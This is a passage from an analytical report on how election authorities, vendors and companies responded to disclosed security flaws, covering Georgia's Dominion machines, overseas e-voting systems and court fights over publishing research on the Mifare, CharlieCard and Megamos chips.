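In September 2020 Voatz took the argument to the Supreme Court, which was considering how broadly to read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. SecurityWeek's *Voatz Under Fire From Infosec Community Over Its Views on Security Research* quotes its brief, which held that "authorized parties" such as consulting firms and members of bug bounty programmes could do the necessary testing. Publishing unvalidated flaws, the company added, could cause harm. Cable and colleagues replied that this would let a company escape scrutiny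 by controlling who tests it. (The court's ruling in the case, *Van Buren*, narrowed the Act.)

The researchers and firms that signed the reply to Voatz had an obvious interest in the outcome. But HackerOne, which sells authorised programmes, signed even though it might well have gained customers under Voatz's rule. Trail of Bits, the kind of authorised tester Voatz recommended, also signed. Its audit had reached the same result as the uninvited researchers, and Voatz had rejected both findings.

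### The sealed report on Georgia's machines

Georgia's dispute over its Dominion machines has run longest and left the most detailed record. Voters and activists sued the state in 2017, while it still used Diebold touchscreens, and Judge Amy Totenberg ordered it to replace them by 2020. Georgia then bought ballot-marking devices from Dominion Voting Systems. Voters make their choices on a touchscreen, and a printer produces a paper ballot that shows those choices in small text and in a QR code. The scanner counts only the QR code, which voters can't read. The plaintiffs considered the new system insecure too and continued their suit.

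In September 2020 the court allowed their experts to test a machine under a confidentiality order and constant video monitoring. Halderman, by then at the University of Michigan, and Drew Springall of Auburn University spent about 12 person-weeks on it. The worst flaw they found involved the file that tells each machine what is on the ballot. County workers prepare this file on a central computer and carry it to the touchscreens on USB sticks. An attacker who altered the file could make every touchscreen install malicious software, so one break-in at a county office could affect polling places across the county.

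This software could change only the QR code, which a hand count of the printed text would reveal, but Georgia required an audit of just one contest every two years. It could also change the text to match, and then only the voter could notice. When Halderman's group ran a mock election on secretly rigged machines, about 6 per cent of voters reported the errors. In November 2020, observers working for Georgia's secretary of state found that 51 per cent of voters barely glanced at their printed ballots, even after a poll worker prompted them to check.

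Halderman and Springall filed their report on 1 July 2021. The judge kept it sealed because she worried that it would help hackers, according to Fortune (2022). The state's lawyers received it immediately, but Dominion, the only party that could write a patch, didn't get it until December, when the court ordered its release to them. In February 2022 the judge allowed the researchers to take it to CISA.

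That June, 11 months after the report, CISA published an advisory, *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X*, which listed nine flaws, credited both researchers and urged officials to deal with the flaws "as soon as possible". The agency had no evidence that anyone had used the flaws in an election, and noted that an attacker would need access to a machine, the central computer or the files in transit. KSL's *Federal review says Dominion software flaws haven't been exploited in elections* quotes a further assessment that states' standard procedures would detect such an attack and made it "very unlikely" to affect an election. Each side has since quoted the part that suits it, but a flaw can be unlikely to change an election and still be worth fixing quickly.

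The Election Assistance Commission, or EAC (2022), which certifies voting systems for the federal government, found that none of the flaws violated the standards under which it had approved the machine, so it had no plans to withdraw certification. It did offer to speed up its review of any patch. The old standards evidently allowed a machine to pass with a flaw that could be used to infect machines across a whole county. The next set would require testers to try to break in.

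### Dominion's patch and its rebuttal

Dominion repaired its software while also paying for a rebuttal. The new version entered federal testing in October 2022. The EAC certified it in March 2023 and later confirmed that the certification covered fixes for the vulnerabilities in the report (EAC 2023). Halderman and Springall had no access to the new version in 2023, so they couldn't check whether the fixes worked.

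The rebuttal came from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. Dominion had not given MITRE a machine to test, so MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) accepted that the attacks were technically possible, but judged all six "operationally infeasible" in a real election. Five would affect only one device at a time. The sixth, through the central computer, could spread, but MITRE thought access controls would prevent it.

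MITRE's assessment assumes, in a footnote, "strict and effective controlled access" to Dominion's hardware and software. This was already untrue when MITRE wrote it, because in January 2021 officials in Coffee County, Georgia, had let outsiders working for allies of Donald Trump copy the election software. According to Halderman, the outsiders had repeated access over weeks and the copies circulated widely. A later election director there found that the county had kept its equipment in a room with an unlocked outside door and daylight showing through the walls. More than 25 experts asked MITRE to retract its report.

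It was still reasonable for MITRE to ask how likely an attack was, because a laboratory demonstration doesn't show that. But in answering, MITRE assumed that the locks worked, which was the main point in dispute. Commissioned reviews can therefore produce very different results. Maryland and California asked reviewers to test the system, whereas Dominion asked MITRE to assess the critic's report without giving it access to the system.

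### Georgia puts off the update

Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, announced in 2023 that the state would not install the update until after the 2024 presidential election. In a letter to legislators, *Setting the Election Security Record Straight* (Georgia Secretary of State, 2023), he wrote that no state had yet used the update in a major election, and that an early check had found it didn't work with Georgia's poll pads, the tablets used to check voters in. He said that discovering this on election day would have caused chaos, and that the state would first try the update in some local elections and inspect every machine before 2024.

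Raffensperger also dismissed the findings as "theoretical and imaginary". He argued that, to change a result, attackers would have to break into 2,700 precincts and tamper with 35,000 pieces of equipment without leaving a trace. That is a good answer to the attacks on single machines, but it doesn't address the attack through a county's central computer, which Halderman and Springall considered the most serious because attackers wouldn't have to visit the precincts.

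After nearly two years, the judge released the report in June 2023 with a few details removed. By then no one in the case opposed its release, and Raffensperger, Dominion and CISA had all joined the plaintiffs in asking for it.

The lawsuit went to a 17-day trial in early 2024. On 31 March 2025 Totenberg dismissed it because the plaintiffs had not shown that the machines had stopped them from voting or kept their votes from being counted. They therefore lacked standing to sue, and she could not decide whether their criticisms were right (ABC News, *Judge in long-running lawsuit declines to block the use of Georgia's voting*). She still wrote that she had substantial concerns about the technology (Route Fifty, *Federal judge dismisses lawsuit that challenged Georgia's electronic voting machine system*, 2025). Raffensperger called the ruling a "resounding vindication" (Georgia Secretary of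 State, 2025).

### The secret ballot in 2026

Georgia still had not installed the update after the 2024 election. This left open a second flaw, which Halderman's group had found in Dominion's ballot scanners and disclosed in October 2022. The scanners give each electronic ballot record a number that looks random, to hide the order in which people voted. But the numbers follow a fixed rule that isn't secret, and anyone who knows it can put the ballots back in order. A simpler rule of the same kind would be to start at 0, add 3 for each ballot and keep only the last digit, which produces the shuffled-looking sequence 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5 and so on.

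Max Springer, a Princeton researcher with no background in security, tried this on the state's May 2026 primary. *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (Springer, 2026) reports that he gave a $20 AI coding tool the published paper and some public records. Within hours it had recovered the order of 1.52 million ballots, 98.9 per cent of those cast in person in 114 counties. These records alone were enough to link only about 1 per cent of early voters to a ballot with certainty. The tool proposed a ballot for nearly every early voter in two places when it also had scanner logs and check-in lists from there.

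Nobody can confirm those matches without asking the voters. One reader objected that people don't always scan their ballots in the order they arrive, and that a single voter who left without voting could shift every later match. Gabriel Sterling of the secretary of state's office said the method involved a fair amount of guessing. These objections may be right about some matches, but a good guess could still harm a voter who fears an employer or a violent spouse.

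Officials had known of the flaw since 2022 and had mostly considered it too complicated to exploit, according to *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system* (Groves, 2026). That judgment was defensible in 2022, but cheap AI tools have made it obsolete. Institutions that have left flaws unfixed because exploiting them took an expert may have to reconsider many of those decisions.

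The Georgia secretary of state's office responded by telling counties to redact some information and refuse some records requests. It also began working with a vendor to scramble the ballot records properly before release. In August the State Election Board rejected a proposal to require the update before the November midterms. *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (Brumback, 2026) reports that a lawyer for the office had told the board that the work would take months, that the legislature had not funded it and that the secretary of state had not certified the new version. Certification was at least partly within the office's own control.

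*The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the office said in late October that there had been no significant software updates since 2019. Georgia thus went into the midterms without the vendor's existing fixes, more than five years after receiving Halderman and Springall's report. About 21 states used the affected scanner software in 2022. Many jurisdictions outside Georgia have since installed the update, but there is no central record of how many.

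### Do locks and seals answer the laboratory?

Officials and vendors have objected for two decades that researchers work in conditions no attacker would have. The Colorado Department of State raised this objection to the report by Halderman and Springall, who had a machine, its passwords and weeks of time. It added that only about 2.5 per cent of the state's ballots in 2020 came from this type of machine. That was a good reason for Colorado to worry less than Georgia, where nearly everyone who votes in person uses one.

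Grotto and Narayan argue more broadly that California's reviewers placed no limits on what the attacker could do and didn't estimate how likely an attack was. They add that someone who wants to subvert an election might find it easier to close polling places or redraw districts. In 2016, Russian government hackers targeted campaign emails and voter registration databases, but there is no evidence that they compromised a voting machine. There is also no credible evidence that attackers have used the flaws described in this section to change an American election result.

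All this is relevant to deciding which flaws to fix first, but it justifies leaving a known flaw open only if the physical safeguards work, and their record is mixed. The Princeton group picked Diebold's lock in seconds, and in Coffee County the people responsible for the locks let outsiders in. Halderman says the passwords were unnecessary because his team found ways around them. Springer never touched a voting machine, so locks and seals were irrelevant to that attack.

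Georgia's officials estimated that installing the update would cost $15 million, or roughly $430 for each of Raffensperger's 35,000 pieces of equipment. A state could reasonably hesitate to spend that much to prevent an unlikely attack, particularly if it expected to replace the machines soon. But in 2023, Georgia's officials put much more weight on the claim that the risk was imaginary than on the cost.

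### How much of the delay certification explains

An ordinary software company can send out a patch overnight, but a voting-machine vendor needs federal or state approval first. Officials then have to test the new version with their other equipment and install it on thousands of machines between elections. The poll-pad problem shows the reason for this caution, since an update that stops people from voting would do more certain harm than a flaw nobody has exploited.

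Still, certification accounts for only a small part of the delay in Georgia. Federal testing took about five of the 64 months between the sealed report and the 2026 midterms, and the court delayed Dominion's receipt of the report by another five. The new version received federal approval almost 20 months before the 2024 election and almost 44 months before the midterms.

In 2025 the secretary of state's office said a proposed $66 million upgrade to remove QR codes from ballots wasn't necessary. It offered a simpler $15 million software patch, but legislators funded neither. In 2026 the office didn't ask for the money. By August its lawyer could truthfully tell the board that the November election was too close to make the change. An election is always approaching, so officials can raise this objection every time unless someone sets a date well in advance and pays for the work.

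Even a legal deadline may not be enough to force a change. In 2024 Georgia legislators banned the use of QR codes to count votes from July 2026, but then failed to provide a replacement. Days before the ban was due to take effect, they postponed it to 2028, as ABC News reported in *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026). The delay therefore can't be blamed on the secretary of state alone. That office ran the elections, but the legislature controlled the money, and each could blame the other.

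### When real flaws meet false claims

Officials also fear that talking about real flaws will help people who spread false claims about elections. After losing in 2020, Trump claimed without evidence that Georgia's machines had deleted or switched votes. Raffensperger refused his request to "find" enough votes to reverse the result, and received threats for it. Dominion sued one of Trump's lawyers for $1.3 billion. After this, officials and vendors had understandable reasons to distrust anyone who said the machines could be hacked.

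The false claims also gave institutions an easy way to discredit researchers. In his 2023 letter, Raffensperger divided the critics quoted in the media into "election-denying conspiracy theorists" and people suing the state, and called both groups' assertions baseless. Halderman had joined other experts in November 2020 in saying publicly that there was no credible evidence of a hacked result. At the 2024 trial, state officials argued that abandoning the Dominion machines would encourage election deniers, according to Law360's *Curling et al v. Raffensperger et al*. Under that argument, false accusations against a product are a reason to keep using it even if it has real faults.

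The officials' fear has some basis. In October 2026, less than two weeks before early voting, James Mills, the executive director of Georgia's Republican-controlled election board, wrote to the Trump administration asking it to examine the machines and force the state to stop using QR codes (Groves 2026, *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines*). His letter combined flaws that researchers had documented with allegations about destroyed election records, for which he gave no specifics. The secretary of state's office called the letter "disingenuous" and accused the board of "trying to cause chaos at the 11th hour". Researchers can't prevent this use of their work, so publishing flaws does carry a risk.

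Keeping the report secret didn't prevent false claims about Dominion, which began before Halderman and Springall had written it and continued during the two years it was under seal. Evidence did more than secrecy to answer those claims, above all the hand count of Georgia's five million paper ballots in 2020. False claims can also make real flaws more dangerous. In Coffee County, people looking for proof of fraud copied the software, which gave potential attackers the material they would need. If Georgia had installed the update, Mills would have had fewer real faults to cite, though the QR codes would have remained.

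Restricting records could also reduce confidence in elections. The ballot-level files that Springer used are public so that outsiders can check the count. Marilyn Marks, whose Coalition for Good Governance was among the plaintiffs, argues that the state should stop recording the identifying information and keep releasing the files. If Georgia withholds the files because its software is out of date, it protects voters' privacy for now but makes it harder for honest outsiders to show that the results are correct.

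## Case records: election authorities in other countries

The US state of Georgia went years without installing an available update on its voting machines. Election authorities in other countries have responded to similar findings in ways ranging from an overnight repair to an arrest. Most first denied there was a problem, and some later added safeguards, stopped using their machines or started paying people to attack their systems. Better technical arguments seldom explain these changes, because the critics had usually made their best arguments at the start.

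### Police in India and Argentina

In 2010 India used about 1.4 million electronic voting machines that kept no paper record. Its Election Commission called them "fully tamper-proof", according to the University of Michigan's *India's electronic voting machines are vulnerable to attack*. Hari Prasad, a security researcher in Hyderabad, had repeatedly offered to help the commission review them, but it never allowed a serious examination. That February an anonymous source lent Prasad a machine, which he studied with Halderman and Rop Gonggrijp, a Dutch activist.

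*Security Analysis of India's Electronic Voting Machines* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2010) reports the results, including two working attacks. One replaced part of the display to show false totals, and the other used a small clip-on device to change the votes in memory. Both needed physical access to a machine. The American digital-rights group EFF pointed out that the team could not get at the software built into the processor because it had promised to return the machine intact.

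According to Halderman, in *Electronic Voting Researcher Arrested Over Anonymous Source*, about ten police officers came to Prasad's home at 5.30 one Saturday morning in August and drove him 14 hours to Mumbai. They gave no specific charge, but told him that they were under pressure from the top and would leave him alone if he named his source. The authorities later accused him of taking the machine from a government warehouse himself, and charged him with housebreaking and theft. Halderman's *Indian E-Voting Researcher Remains in Police Custody* reports that the police had offered no evidence of this. Prasad spent seven days in custody, and EFF (2010) reported later that year that the charges were still pending.

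The police had reason to investigate, since a government voting machine had left official custody and the people who had studied it would not say how. But they offered to leave Prasad alone in return for a name, which is odd if they thought he was the burglar.

Meanwhile, the commission was debating its critics in public. Earlier that month, one of its officials, Alok Shukla, had faced Halderman on a conference panel, Hall, Indiresan and colleagues' *Panel on Indian Electronic Voting Machines (EVMs)* (2010). After hearing both sides, 28 experts signed a letter calling the machines inadequate. The chief election commissioner still told reporters that they were "practically totally tamper proof".

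Political parties influenced the commission more than the researchers had. By August 2010, 16 parties with almost half the seats in parliament had expressed serious concerns. In October some parties asked the commission to consider a paper trail, and it began field trials the following year. In 2013 the Supreme Court called a paper trail indispensable to fair elections and ordered the commission to introduce one in stages. By the 2019 general election, printers throughout the country showed voters a slip of paper before it dropped into a sealed box. The commission needs losing parties to accept its results, so ignoring the parties was much riskier than ignoring a researcher. By adding printers, it could also answer the criticism without admitting that the old machines had been insecure.

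In Buenos Aires, the programmer Joaquín Sorianello told MSA, which makes the Vot.ar voting system, that anyone could download the certificates protecting transmissions between polling stations and the central election office. Techwarm's *Argentinian programmer rewarded with a home raid for exposing e-voting vulnerabilities* reports that MSA never called him back. In July 2015, shortly before a city election, police raided his home and took computers, storage devices and Kindles. This is largely Sorianello's account, but a court dismissed the case against him in 2016. In the year before the dismissal, the raid could have discouraged other programmers from reporting flaws.

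### Dismissal in Estonia and New South Wales

Estonia has offered online voting nationally since 2005, and by 2013 between a fifth and a quarter of voters used it. A team that included Halderman and Drew Springall, who later examined Georgia's machines together, watched the 2013 local elections as accredited observers and rebuilt the system in a laboratory. In May 2014, Springall, Finkenauer and colleagues concluded in *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* that a state-level attacker could alter results. They had seen careless security practices, but thought the main weaknesses lay in the design and would be hard to fix. They recommended that Estonia stop voting online until fundamental technical advances were made.

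The National Election Committee rejected the findings within days. It said that the attacks were not feasible and that the design already accounted for them. It also complained that the researchers had not shared their full results, which makes its certainty hard to justify. It said it had safeguards that would detect an attack, but it would not describe them. It had published some of its source code, but not the software that voters ran on their own computers. The researchers answered the committee's statement point by point in *Our response to the National Election Committee's statement*.

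The committee's complaint about timing was stronger. The team emailed its warning on a Saturday, published on the Sunday and met the committee to explain the technical details on the Tuesday. Online voting for the European Parliament opened that Thursday. Nobody could have redesigned a national voting system in five days, and publishing before the meeting was closer to full disclosure than to coordinated disclosure. The team says it avoided earlier contact to protect its independence and felt obliged to warn Estonia before the vote. A longer embargo might have improved relations, but it could hardly have led to a fix if the only remedy was to stop voting online.

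Politics made the reception worse. According to *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System*, many Estonians took pride in online voting, and one major party had repeatedly called for abolishing it. A foreign critic could therefore easily look like that party's ally. One hostile reply, which Springall and colleagues quoted in their slides, accused them of having a "politically suitable (although technically incompetent) message".

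Estonia kept its system. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), a review of voting methods, concluded that the system still provided no evidence that the tally was correct. Later that year Estonia introduced new software that lets auditors check more of the count. An authority can dismiss its critics in public and still fix some of what they criticised, although the 2014 findings may not have prompted the new software.

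New South Wales, Australia, repaired its iVote voting website in less than a day. About 280,000 people voted through the site in the March 2015 state election, after officials had said it couldn't be tampered with. Halderman and Teague (2015), in *The New South Wales iVote System*, examined the site uninvited while people were voting, using only the code it sent to every browser and a practice version that the Electoral Commission had opened to the public.

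iVote's main server was well configured, but the voting page also loaded a visitor-tracking script from another company's server, which still accepted a weak form of encryption from the 1990s. An attacker who controlled a voter's connection, for instance through an insecure Wi-Fi network, could break that encryption with about seven hours of computing at a cost of about $100. The attacker could then swap in a script that changed the vote before the browser encrypted it. Voters could check their votes by telephone, but they got the number from the same website, so the attacker could send them to a fake line.

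Halderman and Teague reported the flaw to Australia's computer emergency response team on a Friday afternoon, and the commission removed the script around midday on Saturday. By then people had cast about 66,000 votes through the vulnerable site. The last seat in the state's upper house was decided by 3,177 votes. Halderman and Teague found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but they also found no adequate proof that it had gone unexploited.

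The commission publicly treated the risk as small and kept using iVote. In 2019 researchers found serious flaws in Swiss voting software from Scytl, a Spanish company that also supplied iVote (iTnews, *Crypto defect found in Swiss e-voting system*). *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, reports that one of the flaws was also in a system used in a New South Wales state election. The state again corrected most of the problems and carried on.

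During local elections in December 2021, iVote could not cope with demand, and some people who tried to use it were unable to vote. A court annulled the results of three council contests, and the commission dropped iVote before the 2023 state election because of the breakdown.

### The Dutch return to paper

In 2006 one model of voting computer, made by Nedap, handled about 90 per cent of Dutch votes. *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B Voting Computer* (Gonggrijp and Hengeveld, 2007) points out that the machine recorded votes only in memory, so nobody could independently check the result. Gonggrijp had helped found a campaign called We Do Not Trust Voting Computers, which published its own examination of the machine in October 2006. The campaigners also got the machine to play chess, because its supplier had said he would like to see that. EDRi's *Electronic voting machines eliminated in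 the Netherlands* reports that someone with brief access to the machine before an election could gain complete, undetected control of its result. NDI, a Washington organisation that supports elections abroad, reports in *The NGO Campaign on the Security of E-voting Machines in the Netherlands* that the machine's radio emissions could also reveal votes to a listener outside the polling station.

The government tested the machines and set up two commissions. The first found that officials lacked technical knowledge, had become too dependent on vendors and had ignored warning signs. It also found that the certification tests used outdated standards and that the government should have published their results. NDI's *Re-evaluation of the Use of Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* summarises these findings. The problem dated from the 1960s, when Nedap and a research institute first designed a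 voting machine and the interior ministry chose not to set them any legal requirements, according to NDI's *Electronic Voting Project Management in the Netherlands*.

The second commission delivered its report, *Voting with confidence*, in September 2007. In October the Nedap machines lost their certification and parliament withdrew the regulation for approving new ones. Nedap appealed and lost. The ministry chose paper ballots on the commissions' advice, although NDI notes that voting on paper is harder for some groups.

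The reversal took about a year. NDI's *Netherlands* attributes it largely to a handful of well-informed campaigners who used the press and freedom-of-information law, and to commissions that worked quickly. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because the Estonian critics were also well informed and got plenty of press. Unlike the Estonian committee, the Dutch government let people who weren't involved in the original decision judge whether it had been a mistake.

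### How altered votes could pass the Swiss check

Scytl developed the Swiss voting system sVote, and Swiss Post ran it. Voters' devices encrypted their votes, and several servers then shuffled and re-encrypted them in turn, so that nobody could link a decrypted vote to a voter. A dishonest server could have used the shuffle to replace votes unnoticed, so each server had to supply a mathematical proof that the votes coming out were the same as those going in, without revealing how it had rearranged them.

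In simplified form, the proof had three steps:

1. The server published a commitment, a number that was supposed to fix its shuffle without revealing it, like a sealed envelope.
2. It received a random challenge that it could not have predicted.
3. It answered with a calculation that had to fit both the challenge and the commitment.

In sVote, a cheating server could change the contents of the envelope after seeing the challenge, and so make up an answer to fit it. Suppose the system uses two public numbers, H and G. To commit to a value a, the server picks a random number r and publishes Hʳ × Gᵃ. Suppose the server also secretly knows that G = H³. It commits to the value 5 with r = 10 by publishing H¹⁰ × G⁵, which equals H²⁵. Once it has seen the challenge, it can claim to have committed to the value 2 with r = 19, and this claim also passes the check because H¹⁹ × G² equals H²⁵ too.

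A server can't do this without the exponent 3, and with numbers as large as those in a real election, computing the exponent from G and H should be infeasible. But sVote's servers produced these numbers by raising a known number to random powers, so each server had the secret exponents at least briefly. Security depended on the server erasing them, and the verification software didn't check how the numbers had been produced.

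In *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) released faked proofs that passed the check and described two ways to use them. Whoever controlled the first server in the chain could replace votes if they had the random numbers that voters' devices had used for encryption, which they might get by hacking those devices. Whoever controlled the last server, which could decrypt the votes, didn't need those numbers, but that attack worked only with certain election settings. An outsider would first have to take over a server or corrupt its software for either attack, but the proof was supposed to protect the count from insiders.

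The remedy was to generate the public numbers by a fixed procedure that anyone could repeat, and to have auditors check it. Scytl had a formal security proof, but it assumed that the shuffle proof was sound. Lewis and colleagues saw no evidence that the flaw was deliberate, and thought it looked like the work of well-intentioned people who didn't fully understand a complicated protocol.

### Switzerland starts again

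These researchers could study sVote because a Swiss ordinance required its source code to be free and easy to obtain online. The ordinance also entitled anyone "to examine, modify, compile and execute the source code" and to publish studies of it. Swiss Post nevertheless released the code under an agreement that barred signatories from publishing a flaw until 45 days after their last exchange with the owners about it. Copies soon circulated without those terms, and Lewis, Pereira and Teague used one without enrolling in Swiss Post's test.

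The researchers were uninvited and worked from an unofficial copy. Swiss Post and the Federal Chancellery, which supervises online voting, agreed with them on when to announce the findings, whereas Diebold or Sequoia would probably have called a lawyer. Swiss Post acknowledged the flaw and said that experts had identified it in 2017 but that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Swiss Post had evidently not checked the correction well enough.

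The same researchers reported a second flaw in the proofs later that month, and the Chancellery announced a review of certification and approval, according to Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system*. Haines and colleagues found that one weakness also affected sVote's first version, which four cantons had used since 2016. Switzerland used no version of sVote in the May 2019 referendum or the federal elections that October.

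Trials resumed in 2023 with a system that Swiss Post now develops itself. The cantons must offer a permanent bug bounty, and since July 2021 the Chancellery has commissioned its own examinations of the cryptography, software and operations, as well as attempts to break in (Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of systems*). It publishes the reports, including unflattering ones. In one examination, the security firm Orange Cyberdefense had full access to the source code and found a type of flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the underlying machine.

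Swiss Post has fixed some flaws reported through its bounty and credited the people who found them. In 2021 Ruben Santamarta found that a faulty digital signature could, in theory, let an attacker add their own voting cards and vote with them. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 31 December 2021* (2021) names Santamarta, describes the flaw and gives the release that corrected it. The programme offers up to €230,000, though the largest payment listed on YesWeHack's *Swiss Post* page is €40,000.

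Swiss Post accepts few of the reports it receives. It and its partner rejected 84 of the 103 that arrived in the third quarter of 2025, accepted five and were still reviewing the rest, according to Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025). None concerned the cryptography. The 2026 public test brought 85 reports, of which Swiss Post (2026) confirmed six and paid about 38,000 francs. Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that one of the six was high-risk and none was critical.

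These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The system may now be sound, or few cryptographers capable of finding another flaw like the 2019 one may have spent weeks looking. The rules of a public test can also exclude weak points. Swiss Post's 2019 test covered its own infrastructure but excluded other organisations, such as the cantons and printing companies, and even some attacks linked to a relevant risk. Yet sVote relied on printers to keep secret the codes voters used to check their votes. In *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*, the Swiss Federal Chancellery explains the exclusions by saying that there are better ways to control such risks. That is plausible for a printing plant, but it means that a clean result covers only part of the election.

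By November 2026, five cantons were running online voting trials. Basel-Stadt had suspended its trial for the year after a breakdown. Geneva's parliament still voted 78 to 8 to let the canton return to online voting, using Swiss Post's system, as Inside IT's *Genf will E-Voting-Versuche wieder aufnehmen* (2026) reports.

### What moved the authorities

The cases differ in whether the law required publication, whether voters had another way to vote, and who would look bad if the critics were right. The Argentine record has too little information to compare with the others.

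| Place | Legal duty to publish the code | Alternative | Who had most to answer for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | Paper ballots, or a printer on each machine | The commission, which ran the elections and vouched for the machines | Arrest, then printers |
| Estonia | No, but it published part | Paper, which most voters still used | The committee, which ran and defended the system | Dismissal, later new software |
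| New South Wales | No | Polling places, post | The commission, which ran and defended the system | Fast patches, then withdrawal after a breakdown |
| Netherlands | No | Paper ballots | The ministry and its vendors | Withdrawal |
| Switzerland | Yes | Post, polling places | Swiss Post, its vendor and the authorities that approved the system | Suspension, then a new system |

Switzerland's duty to publish made the flaw much harder to deny. Anyone could run the faked proofs through the checking software, and two other experts had independently found the same flaw. The Estonian committee, by contrast, could appeal to safeguards that no outsider could inspect. Publication in Switzerland also exposed a flaw in New South Wales's system, although New South Wales had not adopted the Swiss rule. But the Dutch campaigners succeeded without such a duty, so it can't be essential.

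Institutions can give in to critics more easily when they have an alternative to the system being criticized. The Dutch could go back to paper, and most Swiss voters had never depended on online voting, although suspending it did hurt citizens abroad and some disabled people. But Estonia also had paper ballots, and it kept online voting. In India, returning the whole country to paper would have been a huge step, but adding printers to the voting machines was a much smaller one. Critics may get further if they can offer a remedy short of scrapping the product.

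Who would take the blame seems to explain the most about how these institutions responded. In India, Estonia and New South Wales, the body that judged the criticism had also promised the public that the system was secure, so agreeing with the critics would have meant admitting its own mistake. The Dutch ministry was also at fault, but it handed the question to commissions that had not approved the machines. In Switzerland, the Chancellery could order a review of a system it had not built, and Swiss Post could blame Scytl. Swiss Post will find it harder to blame another company next time. Swisscom, which is also state-owned, will run part of the infrastructure from 2028, but Swiss Post says it remains responsible for development and operation, according to Inside IT's *E-Voting* (2026).

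Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, especially since the outcomes were known before anyone thought of comparing them. Whether voters can see the failure, which is not among the conditions, may matter more. New South Wales kept iVote after 66,000 people had voted through a vulnerable site, but dropped it after an outage. Basel-Stadt stopped its trials over a breakdown, while the other cantons continued theirs after the high-risk finding in August 2026. People who can't vote complain at once and may go to court, but a flaw that nobody has visibly exploited has no identifiable victims to do so.

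## Case records: companies and safety regulators

Election authorities often judged complaints about systems they had chosen themselves. Companies have less control over who decides. A company may need a judge to stop a critic from publishing, and a safety regulator may be able to force the company to repair a product that the company considers sound.

### Three attempts to stop publication

In March 2008 researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen, led by Bart Jacobs, broke the security of the Mifare Classic, a contactless chip that NXP made for travel cards and entry passes. London's Oyster card used it, and the Dutch were about to adopt it for public transport nationwide. The chip relied on a secret cipher. The team worked out how it worked and found they could recover the key in less than a second from one or two exchanges with a genuine card reader. With the key, an attacker could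 copy a card or add credit to it.

Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) says it warned the Dutch government and NXP immediately and in confidence, then withheld the details. It sent NXP the finished paper in June, about four months before a conference in Spain. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reported that the university offered to let an arbitrator decide the publication date, but NXP did not accept. In July NXP asked a court in Arnhem to ban the paper.

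NXP had a reasonable argument. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, NXP said that attacking the chip took considerable expertise, even for someone who knew the cipher, but that public attack software would make it easy. Some customers would need years to change their systems. DutchNews.nl's *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) quotes an NXP director who said the company had wanted to prevent large-scale cloning.

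The court refused to ban the paper on 18 July. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression, so NXP had to show convincingly that a restriction met a pressing social need. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, the judge found that the university had acted with due care and that any damage would come from the faulty chip, for which NXP was responsible, not from the paper.

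NXP was probably right that some of its customers needed years to secure their systems. If so, no ordinary embargo would have been long enough, and banning publication until everyone was safe would have let new customers buy the chip without knowing about the flaw.

Boston's CharlieCard used the same chip. That August, three MIT students, Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, were due to speak about the city's fare system at DEF CON, a hacker conference. They had advertised the talk by asking whether readers wanted free subway rides for life. They met officials from the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority only a few days before the talk. The authority sued on Friday, a judge issued a temporary order on Saturday, and the students cancelled their Sunday talk.

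The order kept little secret, because DEF CON had already given its attendees the slides and the authority attached the students' confidential report to a public court filing. Ten days later a second judge lifted the order and refused the authority's request for five more months. The authority had relied on a clause of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act about sending programs or information that damage a computer, but the judge thought giving a talk to an audience probably didn't count. The students, who said they had always meant to leave out key details, later agreed to help the authority improve its system.

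Volkswagen did better in England in 2013. Flavio Garcia, who had worked on the Mifare paper before moving to the University of Birmingham, had studied another secret cipher, Megamos Crypto, with Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud. It was used in the chips that let a car recognise its own key and start. The cipher had a 96-bit secret key but an internal state of only 56 bits, so an attacker who searched the possible states instead of the possible keys had about a trillion times less work to do. The researchers had told the chip's maker about the weakness nine months before they planned to publish.

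Volkswagen and Thales, which claimed rights in the cipher, sued for breach of confidence. Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction that June. He recognised the value of academic free speech but weighed it against the security of millions of cars. He also objected that the researchers had extracted the cipher from Tango Programmer, a tool for programming car keys that anyone could buy online, because he thought the tool's makers might well have obtained the cipher improperly. The companies accepted that the researchers could legitimately have taken the chip itself apart. They had offered to let the paper appear without the cipher, but the researchers declined.

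The paper finally appeared in August 2015, with one sentence removed.

Article 10 applied in both the Dutch and the English case, and Garcia and Verdult worked on both papers. The main difference was the source of the cipher, which gave Volkswagen a claim for breach of confidence. Birss also had to consider car theft, which is more serious than free rides. The Boston decision depended mainly on the wording of a statute, so the students could win despite giving far less notice than either of the other teams. These cases suggest that how researchers get their information affects their ability to publish at least as much as how politely they disclose it.

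The two-year delay may have given drivers little protection. Tango Programmer was already on sale, so a professional thief didn't need the paper. Volkswagen couldn't fix existing cars with a software update because the cipher was built into the hardware. The injunction probably kept the method from some less skilled thieves while newer models came onto the market. But customers of other carmakers that used the chip also went without a full account of the problem.

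### What recall power adds

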